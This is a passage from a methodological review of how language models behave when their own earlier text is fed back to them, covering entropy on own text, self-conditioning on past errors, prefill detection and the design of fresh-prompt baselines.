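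A base model has learned only to predict text and hasn't had the further training that turns it into an assistant. When the base version of Llama received the same five sets of answers, the assistant Llama's answers no longer stood out. But the base model hadn't written those answers, so this shows only that they are not unusually predictable to a closely related model.

OLMo-3 32B allows a closer test because its developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training. G. and Lindsey compared each checkpoint's entropy on its own text with its entropy on the other models' answers. The base checkpoint showed essentially no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, entropy was lower on the checkpoint's own text only when the text was in the assistant's turn. In the other two formats, it was higher. After direct preference optimisation, which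 trains on pairs of better and worse answers, entropy was lower on the checkpoint's own text in all three formats. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened this gap further.

The first two of these methods do not require the model to learn from text it has just written, so such training is apparently not necessary for the effect. But each checkpoint writes differently, so the growing gap combines changes in how the model processes text with changes in the text itself. Having every checkpoint process every other checkpoint's answers would separate the two.

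### The larger contrast with web text

The same paper reports a much larger gap between Llama's median entropy on its own chat answers (0.02 nats) and on ordinary web pages (1.74 nats). But these texts differ in more than authorship. The answers were explanations in chat format, written in an assistant's even style, while the web pages had no chat format and could be about anything. A model could therefore show a gap this large without responding to authorship at all.

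The reciprocal comparison keeps the prompts and format the same and shows a gap of at most a few tenths of a nat. The smaller figure is the better estimate of the effect of authorship, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because one is a difference between medians and the other a difference between averages. The paper's abstract reports that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text but does not specify the comparison. An evaluator who quotes that ratio as the effect of authorship would probably overstate it.

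### Recognition or predictability

G. and Lindsey call the lower entropy an implicit form of self-recognition. A simpler explanation is that a model's own answers consist mostly of tokens to which it gave high probability, and a run of such tokens lowers the entropy of its later predictions. The surprise of a token is $S = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. When a model samples at a temperature of 1, the average surprise equals the entropy. Average surprise is usually higher for text from elsewhere, although it would be lower for text in which every token was the model's most probable one.

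To test whether surprise affects entropy, the researchers added a single token to a fixed context and measured the entropy before ($H$) and after ($H'$). They chose tokens ranging from the model's first choice to much less likely ones. The results roughly followed a line:

$$\frac{H'-H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

The slope $a$ was similar for chat and web text, so a token more surprising than expected tended to raise entropy in both. The constant $\beta$, which is the change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected, was near zero for web text and strongly negative for chat. But all 20 chat measurements came from the very start of a reply. The first word of an answer narrows down much of what can follow, so some of the drop in entropy may come from that position and not from the chat format.

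The researchers identified patterns of internal activity that track surprise. Artificially pushing the model toward the high-surprise end of these patterns also raised the entropy of its output, so surprise is at least part of the cause. Some evidence suggests it is not the whole cause. One test replaced the assistant's own turns with text by Qwen-2.5-3B and kept the assistant model and chat format the same. The internal patterns that track entropy and surprise then pointed in almost unrelated directions. But a 3-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one write very differently, so this swap changes the quality of the text as well as its authorship.

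Changing the persona a model plays had a smaller effect than we might expect if only style mattered. When all five models answered as pirates, or all as scientists, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text. Llama had higher entropy when it processed text in a different persona from the one that wrote it than when the personas matched, and its entropy was lowest with the default assistant persona. Two histories by the same model can therefore differ in how familiar they are, so "own text" is better treated as a matter of degree.

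If entropy is lower when the context holds the model's own text, the model's next outputs vary less, but this doesn't show which outputs become more likely. The model could become more confident in a correct answer, a wrong one or a cheerful ending. To find out which, researchers need to swap in histories with different content and measure the model's behaviour.

### Past errors and later accuracy

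*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* used a task simple enough for experimenters to control every earlier answer. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn the user names one word, and the model must add its number to a running total. The context supplies all the knowledge and steps needed, so a mistake at turn 100 means the model failed to keep carrying out steps it could do at turn 1.

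The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone reduced accuracy. With the number of turns unchanged, accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

Larger models handled long histories better. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy again fell as the error rate in the history rose. The researchers suggest that this comes from the models' ability to learn from examples in the context, which is otherwise useful. A model that is good at continuing patterns may also continue a pattern of wrong sums.

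With thinking enabled, Qwen3 models showed no such decline, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The software removes these models' written working from later contexts, and the researchers found that the models did not refer back to earlier answers in their working. If so, a model must be adding up all the numbers again, because a running total needs either the previous answer or every previous word. Thinking would then protect the model by letting it bypass the swapped text, rather than by helping it use that text sensibly.

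The paper's scoring is hard to reconcile with that account. A turn counts as correct if the change from the previous total is right, even if the previous total was wrong. If the history gives 60 when the true total is 57, and the next number is −10, the expected answer is 50. A model that recalculates from the beginning would answer 47 and be marked wrong. Either the scoring worked differently in this experiment, or the models relied on their earlier answers more than the description suggests.

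Asking a model to reason step by step did not have the same benefit as thinking. Gemma3 models still did worse after histories with errors, including histories where a program had written wrong reasoning to match each wrong answer. Telling the Gemma3 models to check earlier totals improved their accuracy at first, but the checks filled the context sooner and accuracy later collapsed.

The paper also reports signs of self-conditioning in more realistic agent tasks. From annotated records of failed runs, the researchers estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that need tools and research), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). This evidence is much weaker than the controlled experiment because nobody swapped the histories, so an agent that repeats a mistake may be influenced by its earlier attempt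 or may be unable to do the task.

### Errors that the model has already spotted

A model that copies an error without noticing it might do better if it knew about the error. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 11 models on mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and number puzzles. The models solved each problem either with no draft or after being given one or two wrong drafts to check. The problems were moderately hard, and strong open models had given both right and wrong answers to them.

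The drafts, some written by the tested model and some by another, were added to the user's message and replaced nothing, so this is not strictly a swap. The prompt was also longer and included an extra task, but these changes cannot explain the whole drop in accuracy, because correct drafts generally improved accuracy. Removing the instruction to check the draft did not restore the original accuracy either.

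Most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics when given one or two wrong drafts. The strongest models lost much less. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's score from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94.2% to 90.4%. On the 2024 contest, GPT-5 lost less than a point and Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing.

The researchers then tried two ways of making the error known. In one, they stated repeatedly in the prompt that the draft was incorrect. In the other, they kept only the attempts in which the model itself had judged the draft incorrect. On the 2024 AIME, the results differed between models.

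| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Prompt labels the draft incorrect | Model judges the draft incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.2% | 43.8% | 25.0% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 48.8% | 49.0% |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.5% | 53.1% | 60.6% | 76.0% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 76.9% | 93.3% |

GPT-OSS-20B solved barely half as many problems as usual even when it correctly rejected the draft. Counting only these attempts should have raised its score, because attempts that spot an error are probably better than average. Both Nemotron models did better after rejecting the draft than they had with no draft, but this selection may explain some of the improvement, so the result does not prove that a rejected draft helped them.

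The table covers only ten problems, with 16 attempts at each, and results on the larger sets are more mixed. On the Game of 24, in which the solver combines four numbers to make 24, GPT-OSS-20B recovered completely after rejecting the draft (79.0%, against 78.5% with no draft). It also recovered on the general-knowledge questions, but not on graduate-level science questions, where it scored 25.0% instead of 44.8%. Whether spotting an error is enough for recovery therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

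Cheng and colleagues also used the Game of 24 to measure copying. Every solution is a formula that can be drawn as a tree, with numbers at the ends and operations at the branches. The distance between two trees is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one into the other. New solutions were closer to the wrong draft when the model had received that draft than when it had not. This was mostly true even when the model had correctly rejected the draft, so the rejected text still influenced the form of the next attempt in cases where accuracy recovered.

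One of their experiments was a true feedback loop in which GPT-OSS-20B solved a problem, received its own solution as a draft, and repeated the process. Its accuracy gradually declined, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent attempts steadily improved. An evaluator who looked only at the last draft would underestimate what the model can do on a fresh prompt.

Training reduced the effect but did not remove it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding an error, which raised its score when given a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6% on the same ten problems. The training also led the model to make less use of correct drafts.

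### The same mistake in different roles

None of these results shows that a model is especially influenced by its own mistakes, because a wrong answer from a user might do as much harm. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, compared the two in ten models by presenting a wrong answer either as the assistant's own answer from earlier turns or as a suggestion from the user, who never said it was wrong.

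On 43 problems about shapes, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.6% after two wrong assistant turns and to 17.9% after a wrong suggestion from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 38.1% and 41.3%, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell less, from 84.6% to 79.3% after the assistant's errors and to 68.6% after the user's. The paper's headline drops of 37% and 39% are averages of relative declines, and the average drops in percentage points are about 20 and 22.

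In these comparisons, the assistant's error appears twice and the user's only once. The tests on smaller open models are fairer because the researchers also tried a single assistant error. The scores below are averages over six sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | No error | One assistant error | Five assistant errors | One user error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0% | 48.1% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
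| Gemma-2-2B | 41.2% | 24.2% | 15.7% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 58.8% | 49.3% | 50.0% |

A single error did more damage in all three models when it came from the user than when it came from the assistant. Repetition made the assistant's errors more harmful, and in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, five assistant errors did more damage than one user error. In a long loop, the number of repetitions may therefore matter more than whether the turn is labeled "user" or "assistant".

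Opinions showed a different pattern. Three proprietary models answered yes or no to 56 controversial claims, 50 times each. Without any earlier statement, they departed from their usual answer less than 5% of the time. They reversed it in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as the assistant's earlier answer, and in 18% when it appeared as the user's view. The difference was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 40% and 25%. This difference could reflect pressure to stay consistent with an apparent earlier commitment, but repetition could also explain it, because the assistant's view again appeared twice and the user's once.

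Repeated answers also made the models' outputs less varied. On graduate-level science questions with four options, Gemma-2-9B's choices over 50 attempts had an entropy of 0.86 bits with no earlier answer, where 2 bits would mean an even spread. Entropy fell to 0.20 bits after five copies of a wrong answer and to zero after ten. Copies of the correct answer had nearly the same effect. The wrong answers were random picks from the options, not the model's own mistakes. A model's outputs can therefore narrow sharply around text it did not write, which is a reason not to treat low entropy in a loop as a sign of self-recognition.

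For open-ended questions, Nam and colleagues did use the models' own answers, drawing one response at random and inserting it as the assistant's earlier reply. On one set of questions from real users, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 49 different responses in 50 attempts with no history, 34 after two copies of an earlier response and 8 after five. GPT-4.1 barely changed, going from 48 to 46. Ordinary conversations rarely contain five identical copies of one reply, however, so the experiment probably exaggerates how quickly responses would become less varied in a natural run.

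### When the inserted text is detectable

A swapped history changes the content of the context, but it usually also introduces text the model was unlikely to write. Any difference in the next output could come from either change. In the running-total task, for example, the correct number is usually the model's most likely answer, so raising the error rate also adds more unlikely tokens to the context.

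Models can sometimes detect text they did not write. G. and Lindsey told Llama-3.1-70B that there was a 50% chance that researchers had prefilled its answer, meaning that they had written the beginning of it. The model answered a question such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and was then asked whether its answer contained a prefill. The researchers chose five subject areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, and in these areas the probability of a "prefilled" verdict ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. Because of that choice, and because the prompt told the model what to look for, these figures do not estimate how often models detect inserted text in general.

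To find out what the verdict depends on, they altered Llama's stored record of the question. After the model had freely chosen and described a food, they replaced the record of the open question with that of a request to describe haggis. The model could then report a prefill that had never happened. Swaps like this produced false reports in all eight subject areas, though not always at the same stage of the answer. In the opposite test, making the stored question match a real prefill nearly eliminated detection in four of the five areas. The model seems to compare what the question called for with what the answer contains.

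The comparison did not use the internal patterns that track surprise. Editing only those patterns left the verdict unchanged, while editing everything else reproduced the full effect. Asking the model whether anything looks wrong, a common check on swapped histories, could therefore miss an insertion that still affects the model's next-token probabilities.

Prefills also affected entropy when nobody asked the model about them. The rest of the answer had higher entropy when an opening such as "Haggis is" followed the open question about food than when it followed a request to describe haggis. The paper's figure, caption and discussion all give this direction, but one sentence in the text gives the reverse. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the opening narrowed a question that the model would otherwise have answered in many ways. G. and Lindsey conclude that a model's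 behaviour after a prefill is not its natural behaviour, which complicates evaluations that rely on prefills.

Editing only part of a history can make it contradict itself. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* notes that this happens when experimenters change an answer but leave its correct working in place. The experiment then tests how the model handles contradictions rather than how it responds to its own errors.

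Detection could bias results in either direction, so researchers can't correct for it by assuming just one. A model that notices foreign text might ignore it, which would make the history seem less influential. An unfamiliar context might also lead to mistakes that no natural run would contain, which would make the history seem more influential. The best response is to insert text that the model could plausibly have written. Nam and colleagues did this for the problems about shapes by inserting the model's own most frequent mistake. Accuracy still fell sharply in two of three models, so improbable errors are not necessary for the effect. The match was imperfect, though, because the researchers used a random number when a model had never made a mistake on a problem.

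### Paraphrases and reciprocal swaps

Paraphrasing can separate content from wording. An experimenter takes one answer from the tested model and one from another model, and has each model paraphrase the other's answer. The two original answers and two paraphrases give four histories.

| | Worded by the tested model | Worded by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| **Content from the tested model** | Its original answer | The other model's paraphrase |
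| **Content from the other model** | The tested model's paraphrase | The other model's original answer |

Comparing the two rows within a column shows the effect of content with the writer's wording held roughly constant, and comparing the two columns within a row shows the effect of wording. If the next output depends on content and hardly changes with wording, unfamiliar phrasing cannot explain much of the result. G. and Lindsey did not run a test like this, so it is unclear how much of their entropy gap would remain if the wording changed.

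Paraphrases bring their own complications. A model may drop details or soften the tone, and the telephone-game experiments showed that texts can drift even under an instruction to rephrase. The experimenter therefore has to check that the content has survived. Unusual content also remains unusual in familiar words. It helps to calculate the average surprise of each history, using the tested model's own probabilities, and to compare histories with similar values. For a history of $m$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_m$, the average is

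$$\bar{S} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \log p(w_k \mid \text{everything before } w_k)$$

Reciprocal swaps deal with unfamiliarity differently, by making each text familiar to one model and unfamiliar to the other. Suppose model A apologises in 40% of its next turns after its own history and 15% after B's, while model B apologises in 35% after A's history and 10% after its own. Switching from B's history to A's adds 25 percentage points for both models, while switching from model B to model A adds only 5 with either history. Most of the difference in apologies therefore comes from the text. Testing only model A could not have ruled out that it apologised less after B's history because that history was unfamiliar.

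To check the cancellation, suppose foreign text made every model apologise 10 percentage points more often. Model A would then apologise 25% of the time after B's history, and model B would apologise 45% of the time after A's. The measured effect of the text would shrink to 15 points for A and grow to 35 for B, but the average would still be 25. The bias cancels only if foreign text affects both models about equally. If one model is much better at detecting insertions, some of the bias remains.

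Agent logs are harder to test with either method because even an untouched log contains a lot of text the model didn't write. G. and Lindsey do not know how the own-text effect behaves in such mixtures. An experimenter who rewrites the model's notes also has to keep them consistent with the tool results. If the notes record that a test passed but the log records that it failed, the agent may stop to investigate.

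## Fresh-prompt baselines and what each leaves uncontrolled

Before attributing a behaviour to a loop, an evaluator needs to know how often the model would behave the same way with none of its own text in the context. A swapped history shows only the effect of replacing one earlier text with another, so evaluators usually get this figure from a baseline, a condition that leaves out some or all of what the loop adds. But the fortieth turn of a conversation differs from a fresh prompt in many ways at once, including the question it contains, the amount of text before it, and the topic that has developed by then. Each baseline removes some of these differences and leaves others. The five baselines below all assume the same model and temperature as the loop.

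| Baseline | What it holds fixed | What still differs from a late turn | Wrong conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn of the run | Opening prompt | Question, length, topic, turn position | Any change since turn 1 comes from feedback |
| Many independent answers to the opening prompt | Opening prompt and number of chances to show the behaviour | Question, length, topic, turn position | The model has no tendency toward anything missing from these answers |
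| Late-turn question in a new context | Question | Length, topic information, turn position, role format | The whole gap is the effect of the model's own text |
| New context padded with neutral text | Question, length and, if the padding has turns, role format | Topic information, and how natural the history is | Any remaining gap comes from authorship |
| Equally long loop on a neutral task | Length, turn position, role format, authorship | Topic and kind of task | A behaviour missing here does not depend on feedback |

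### The opening prompt, once or many times

Every run already contains a first turn, so using it as the baseline requires no extra runs. However, later questions may be harder or more likely to elicit the behaviour. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) controlled for difficulty by calibrating it for each model and then holding it fixed. Models tracked quantities such as a budget or a warehouse's stock over 100 turns, with an exact answer at every turn. Accuracy still fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, so harder questions cannot explain the fall.

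The longer context could still explain the lower accuracy. In a second condition, Şenol replaced the transcript with a short, program-computed summary of the correct state, and accuracy stayed 52 to 59 percentage points higher than with the transcript. The summary shortened the context, removed the model's replies and supplied the right numbers all at once. Şenol notes that the result therefore supports the summary as a remedy but doesn't show which of the three changes mattered.

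Sampling many independent answers to the opening prompt, instead of just one, lets an evaluator estimate how often a behaviour appears and match the number of chances it has to appear. If a model mentions some topic in 3% of fresh answers, thirty independent answers will contain at least one mention 60% of the time. One mention in a thirty-turn transcript is therefore no evidence of feedback.

Independent repeats can also expose errors in measurement. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) compared five-turn conversations with asking the same question five separate times, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Claude's stated confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points over the conversation and by only 0.4 across the repeats. This is weak evidence because there were only fifteen questions per model, and the two conditions differed in their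 prompts as well as their history. The repeats used the original question every time, while the conversations continued with requests to elaborate, one of which asked what the model was most and least confident about.

The same study reports calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Between the first and second repeats, it dropped from 0.327 to 0.005 for Gemini, from 0.292 to 0.055 for Claude and from 0.354 to 0.123 for GPT-5.2. Harshavardhan interprets this as a natural improvement that conversation then disrupts. But the repeats ran in separate contexts and the models' parameters did not change, so nothing could carry over. A large drop at the same point in all three models probably comes from scoring or data handling, which makes the calibration results for the conversations hard to trust as well.

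### The late question in a new context

Asking the late-turn question in a new context removes the difference between questions, but only if the question makes sense alone. "And does George like it too?", for example, depends on earlier turns. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label users' later turns in real conversations with chatbots. It labelled 36.4% as self-contained requests, 30.5% as follow-ups with concrete feedback and 33.1% as follow-ups without such feedback. An evaluator could safely move only the self-contained requests into a new context unchanged.

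The researchers then had GPT-5.2 and three open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) answer users' later messages in 350 conversations. Each model answered with the full conversation in its context and with each of four reduced contexts. GPT-5 chose the better answer, or declared a tie, for both quality and staying on topic. One researcher checked 80 of its verdicts and agreed with more than 90% of them. The last two columns below give the number of models for which the reduced context was comparable to the full one.

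| Reduced context | What the model receives besides the current message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last turn only | The previous message and reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Summarised | All user messages, with one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Assistant omitted | All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Everything deleted | Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

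Huang and colleagues use a lenient standard, calling two win rates "comparable" when their confidence intervals overlap or lie within 10 percentage points of each other, so the win rates themselves can be further apart. Even by this standard, a late question asked without the earlier turns was never an adequate substitute for the conversation. An evaluator who used it as a baseline would confuse the effect of the model's replies with the effect of the model not knowing what the user was talking about.

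Omitting only the assistant's replies avoids much of that problem, but this condition also added a standing instruction to focus only on the user's most recent message. The full-context condition had no such instruction, so some of the difference between the two may come from the instruction.

The replies in the main experiment came from the datasets, not from the tested models, so the experiment tests the value of an assistant's earlier replies in general. The appendix reports a separate test in which each model received its own replies. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still wrote better answers with the full conversation, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did at least as well when their replies were left out.

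The users wrote their messages in response to a different model, so the comparison doesn't establish that reading their own text harms those two models. If a user complains about "the second one" and the tested model's reply has no second item, the full context is confusing in a way that a natural conversation would not be. Using the stored replies could remove this mismatch, but then the model would not be reading its own text. The results also vary by type of message. On follow-ups, answers written without the assistant's replies won about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2, while on self-contained requests the two contexts did about equally well.

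Scripted user messages solve the problem of fit. In another experiment, Şenol used 48 mathematics problems that an existing benchmark had already divided into pieces (here four to nine per problem). Şenol revealed the pieces in a fixed order, so the user messages did not depend on the model's replies. At the last turn, GPT-4o-mini solved 69% of the problems with its own replies in the context and 90% without them. Mistral-7B solved 6% with its replies and 35% without them, because with them present it tended to keep requesting more information after it had everything. Llama-4 Scout solved 85% and 96%, a difference that chance could explain. Removing the replies also shortened the context and moved the user's messages closer together, so Şenol does not attribute the effect to the content of the replies alone.

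A single prompt that contains the whole task is another common baseline, and it can greatly exaggerate the role of feedback. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, gave five models 627 tasks of six kinds, once as a complete message and once in pieces. Splitting the task lowered scores by an average of 18.6 points on a 100-point scale, ranging from 13.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. They then kept the user's messages and replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". This recovered only 2.7 points on average, so most of the loss probably had other causes, such as receiving the information piece by piece.

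The average effect is small, but there were large effects in both directions. Neutral replies raised scores by 22.3 points on tasks that required function calls and lowered them by 13.3 on programming tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 14.9 points lower with neutral replies. Some earlier replies evidently contained useful work, so deleting them removed that work along with any errors.

Chance also affects the results. On tasks with a right or wrong outcome, 51% of failures became successes with neutral replies, and 15% of successes became failures. Some of these reversals would have occurred if the last answer had been regenerated with the history unchanged. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 edits of a single turn at a temperature of 0, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. A fair comparison requires regenerating the last answer under both histories.

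### Too little of the setting, or too much of the loop

A fresh prompt can miss a tendency that appears only when the model has room to choose. Suppose a model writes poetry in 30% of its answers to "write whatever you like" and never when asked to convert a date. If conversations with no set topic end in poetry 30% of the time, an evaluator who uses date conversions as the baseline will attribute all the poetry to the loop. The same evaluator would find no effect of the loop if the baseline were "write whatever you like".

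A loop's opening prompt may not be an adequate baseline on its own. Many self-play conversations start with a greeting, which a model naturally answers with another greeting, so even a thousand independent answers to "hello" would provide little evidence of what the model writes when it has to find a subject. The baseline should also include fresh prompts that leave the model as free as the loop does, for example by asking it to choose a subject and write about it at length.

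The opposite error is to put text from late in the loop into the fresh prompt. Suppose a conversation has ended in mutual thanks, and an evaluator copies the last message, "Thank you for this beautiful exchange, what stays with you?", into a new context. The model answers effusively 70% of the time, compared with 75% in the loop. This small difference may understate the loop's effect, because the 70% is the rate after that particular message, and such messages may be common only because loops produce them. To catch this error, the evaluator can check whether someone who had never seen the run could plausibly have written the prompt.

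In a rewriting chain, the model receives only the instruction and the latest text. Pasting that text into a new context therefore reproduces the next step exactly, which makes the comparison meaningless. A proper baseline would use someone else's text of similar length, subject and tone.

Summaries can have the same effect. In Huang and colleagues' summarised condition, the tested model wrote the summaries, so a mistake or a change of tone could survive in a single sentence. Şenol avoids this by having a program write the summaries. User messages can also carry traces of the replies they answer, so Li and colleagues limit their conclusions to conversations in which the user's messages stay the same. In self-play, the other speaker is also a model, so deleting one speaker's turns leaves half of the model-written text in place.

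### Padding with neutral text

The length of a context can affect a model's behaviour even when the added text is irrelevant to the question. To control for this, an evaluator can pad the new context with neutral text to match the transcript's length. This can take a lot of padding. In the conversations Huang and colleagues studied, full histories reached 25,000 to 55,000 characters by the eighth exchange, while the user's messages alone came to between 5,000 and 10,000.

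Li and colleagues tested the effect of length in 264 of their conversations by repeating "Acknowledged" until each reply had as many words as the original. Scores rose by 6.8 points over the original history, compared with 6.9 points for a single "Acknowledged", so the best estimate is that shortening the history contributed almost nothing to the gain. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference is −3.9 to 3.5 points, so shortening could account for as much as 3.9 of the 6.9 points. These conversations were also fairly short, and length alone did reduce accuracy over 100 turns in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

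Repetitive padding also creates a context that no natural run would contain. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their filler is highly regular and that the test rules out only simple shortening as an explanation. They also measured length in words separated by spaces rather than in tokens, so the lengths the model processes match only approximately.

Huang and colleagues looked for "context pollution", in which something from an earlier reply wrongly carries over into a later one. For example, a user who had received code for one method of plotting data asked for a different method, and the new code kept a setting from the old one. A language model flagged pollution in 104 of 729 answers by GPT-5.2, or 14%. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with random Wikipedia passages or random code of the same length and generated the answers again, the pollution disappeared in all 96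 cases of the three most common kinds.

They conclude that the content of the replies matters more than their length. That is probably right, but this test was almost certain to support it, because the new answers could not carry over a setting or an invented fact that was no longer in the context. They also tested only answers that had already gone wrong, some of which would have been right on a second attempt with the original history. A measure that does not refer to the earlier replies, such as whether the new code runs, would have been more informative about length.

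In one of these tests, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier replies and called them "unrelated garbage text". An evaluator measuring apologies would have counted this one as a baseline response, although the padding had caused it. Placing the neutral text in the user's message, as an attached document, makes the history more natural and such responses less likely, but the context no longer matches the loop's format of alternating turns.

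### A loop on a neutral task

In the strictest of these baselines, the evaluator runs the whole procedure on a subject unrelated to the behaviour. If two copies of a model tend to end up thanking each other after forty turns, the evaluator can have another two copies plan a week of meals for forty turns, then give both pairs the same final message. The two conversations will match in number of turns, speaker labels and authorship, and will be close in length.

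A meal-planning conversation differs from an open one in subject, and it gives the model less freedom because each turn has a task. If thanks appear only in the open conversation, feeding the model its own text may still be essential, because the behaviour may require both repetition and a suitable subject. If thanks are about as common after meal planning, the original topic was probably not the cause. Testing several neutral tasks, including some nearly as open as the original conversation, would better show what is necessary.

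*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) includes a short version of this control. In each trial, a model received an opening instruction, wrote one continuation and then answered a question about whether there was any direct subjective experience in the interaction. Another language model judged whether the answer reported such an experience. The self-referential instruction asked the model to focus on focus itself, feed its output back into its input, and avoid "abstract, third-person explanations".

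In one control, the model wrote a history of the Roman Empire, building continuously on its previous outputs. In another, it generated ideas about consciousness as a concept. In the third, it was asked only the final question. Each model had 50 trials per condition.

| Model | Question alone | Ideas about consciousness | Roman history | Self-referential instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (each) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
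| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 100% | 22% | 82% | 100% |

The Roman history control has the same three steps and a similar instruction to build on earlier output, but without the self-referential content. So for six of the seven models, writing a continuation and answering a question about it was not enough to produce a report of experience.

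But the control also omits the ban on abstract, third-person explanations. The usual denial, that as an AI the model has no subjective experience, is close to such an explanation. The self-referential instruction may therefore produce reports of experience partly by discouraging denials. Berg and colleagues found consistently high rates of these reports across five versions of the instruction, but all five include some form of the ban. To separate the effect of the ban from that of self-reference, they could have asked models to describe a chess position moment by moment under the same ban.

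The same gap affects another experiment, in which the researchers weakened or strengthened internal features of Llama 3.3 70B associated with deception and role-play. After the self-referential instruction, the model affirmed that it was conscious in 96% of trials with these features weakened and 16% with them strengthened. After the control instructions, it never did so with the features either weakened or strengthened. This shows that the features matter in combination with the self-referential instruction, but not which part of that instruction their effect depends on.

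No condition involved a long loop either. The instruction describes continuous feedback, but the software fed the model's output back only once, when the continuation became part of the context for the final question. That was enough to take four models from 0% to 100%. An evaluator who found such reports after a fifty-turn conversation, and used only the bare question as a baseline, would attribute them to the fifty turns of feedback, even though one instruction can produce them.

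An unrelated task is not necessarily neutral. Claude 4 Opus's rate of reporting subjective experience was 100% on the question alone and fell to 82% after writing Roman history. In a related experiment, models scored lower for introspection on logical paradoxes after the Roman history instruction than with no instruction. The 100% figure is doubtful, though, because the sample answers printed in the paper for that condition, such as "I cannot identify a clear subjective experience", mostly express uncertainty and seem inconsistent with a perfect rate.

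Berg and colleagues also asked each model to describe its current state in five adjectives and measured how similar the answers were. The average similarity was 0.603 with no instruction, 0.628 after the Roman history instruction and 0.657 after the self-referential one, so nearly half of the rise appeared without any self-referential content. One likely reason is that both instructions contain the words "focus" and "disciplined", and the answers printed in the paper for both conditions include "focused" and "disciplined". Some of the convergence looks like models repeating the prompt, though the researchers suggest that it may reflect a shared attractor.

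### Dividing a difference among its causes

An evaluator can order several baselines so that each adds one more feature of the loop. Suppose the evaluator measures how often a model's next turn is about gratitude and gets the following hypothetical results.

| Condition | Rate | Increase | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompt | 4% | | |
| Neutral padding of equal length | 10% | 6 points | Length and the presence of earlier turns |
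| Another model's text on the same topic | 35% | 25 points | Topic and a natural history |
| The model's own loop | 55% | 20 points | Whatever distinguishes the model's own text from the other model's |

The loop's rate is 51 points above the fresh prompt's. In this sequence of conditions, length accounts for 12% of the difference, topic for 49% and the model's own text for 39% (20 points). If we had compared only the first and last conditions, we would have attributed all 51 points to feedback. The model's own text may also differ from the other model's in tone or in how far the topic has developed, so the 20 points can't be attributed to authorship alone.

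The evaluator needs enough samples to distinguish the smaller steps from chance. With 100 per condition, the 6-point increase from padding has a standard error of 3.6 points and could easily be chance. With 400, the standard error falls to 1.8 points. The ranking of the steps also depends on whether the evaluator compares percentage points or ratios. Padding adds the fewest percentage points, but it multiplies the rate by 2.5, while the model's own text multiplies it by only 1.6.

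The shares also depend on the order of comparison. On this ladder, the evaluator changed the topic first and the author second. To reverse the order, the evaluator needs another condition, in which the model itself wrote a history of equal length on a neutral subject. Suppose the rate in that condition is 12%.

| | Another author's text | The model's own text |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral subject** | 10% | 12% |
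| **Gratitude** | 35% | 55% |

Changing the author first now adds 2 points, and changing the topic afterwards adds 43. In the original order, topic added 25 points and own text 20. Both orders start at 10% and end at 55%, and no measurement can show that one of them is correct. They disagree because the two causes interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. If $r$ is the rate in each condition, the size of the interaction is

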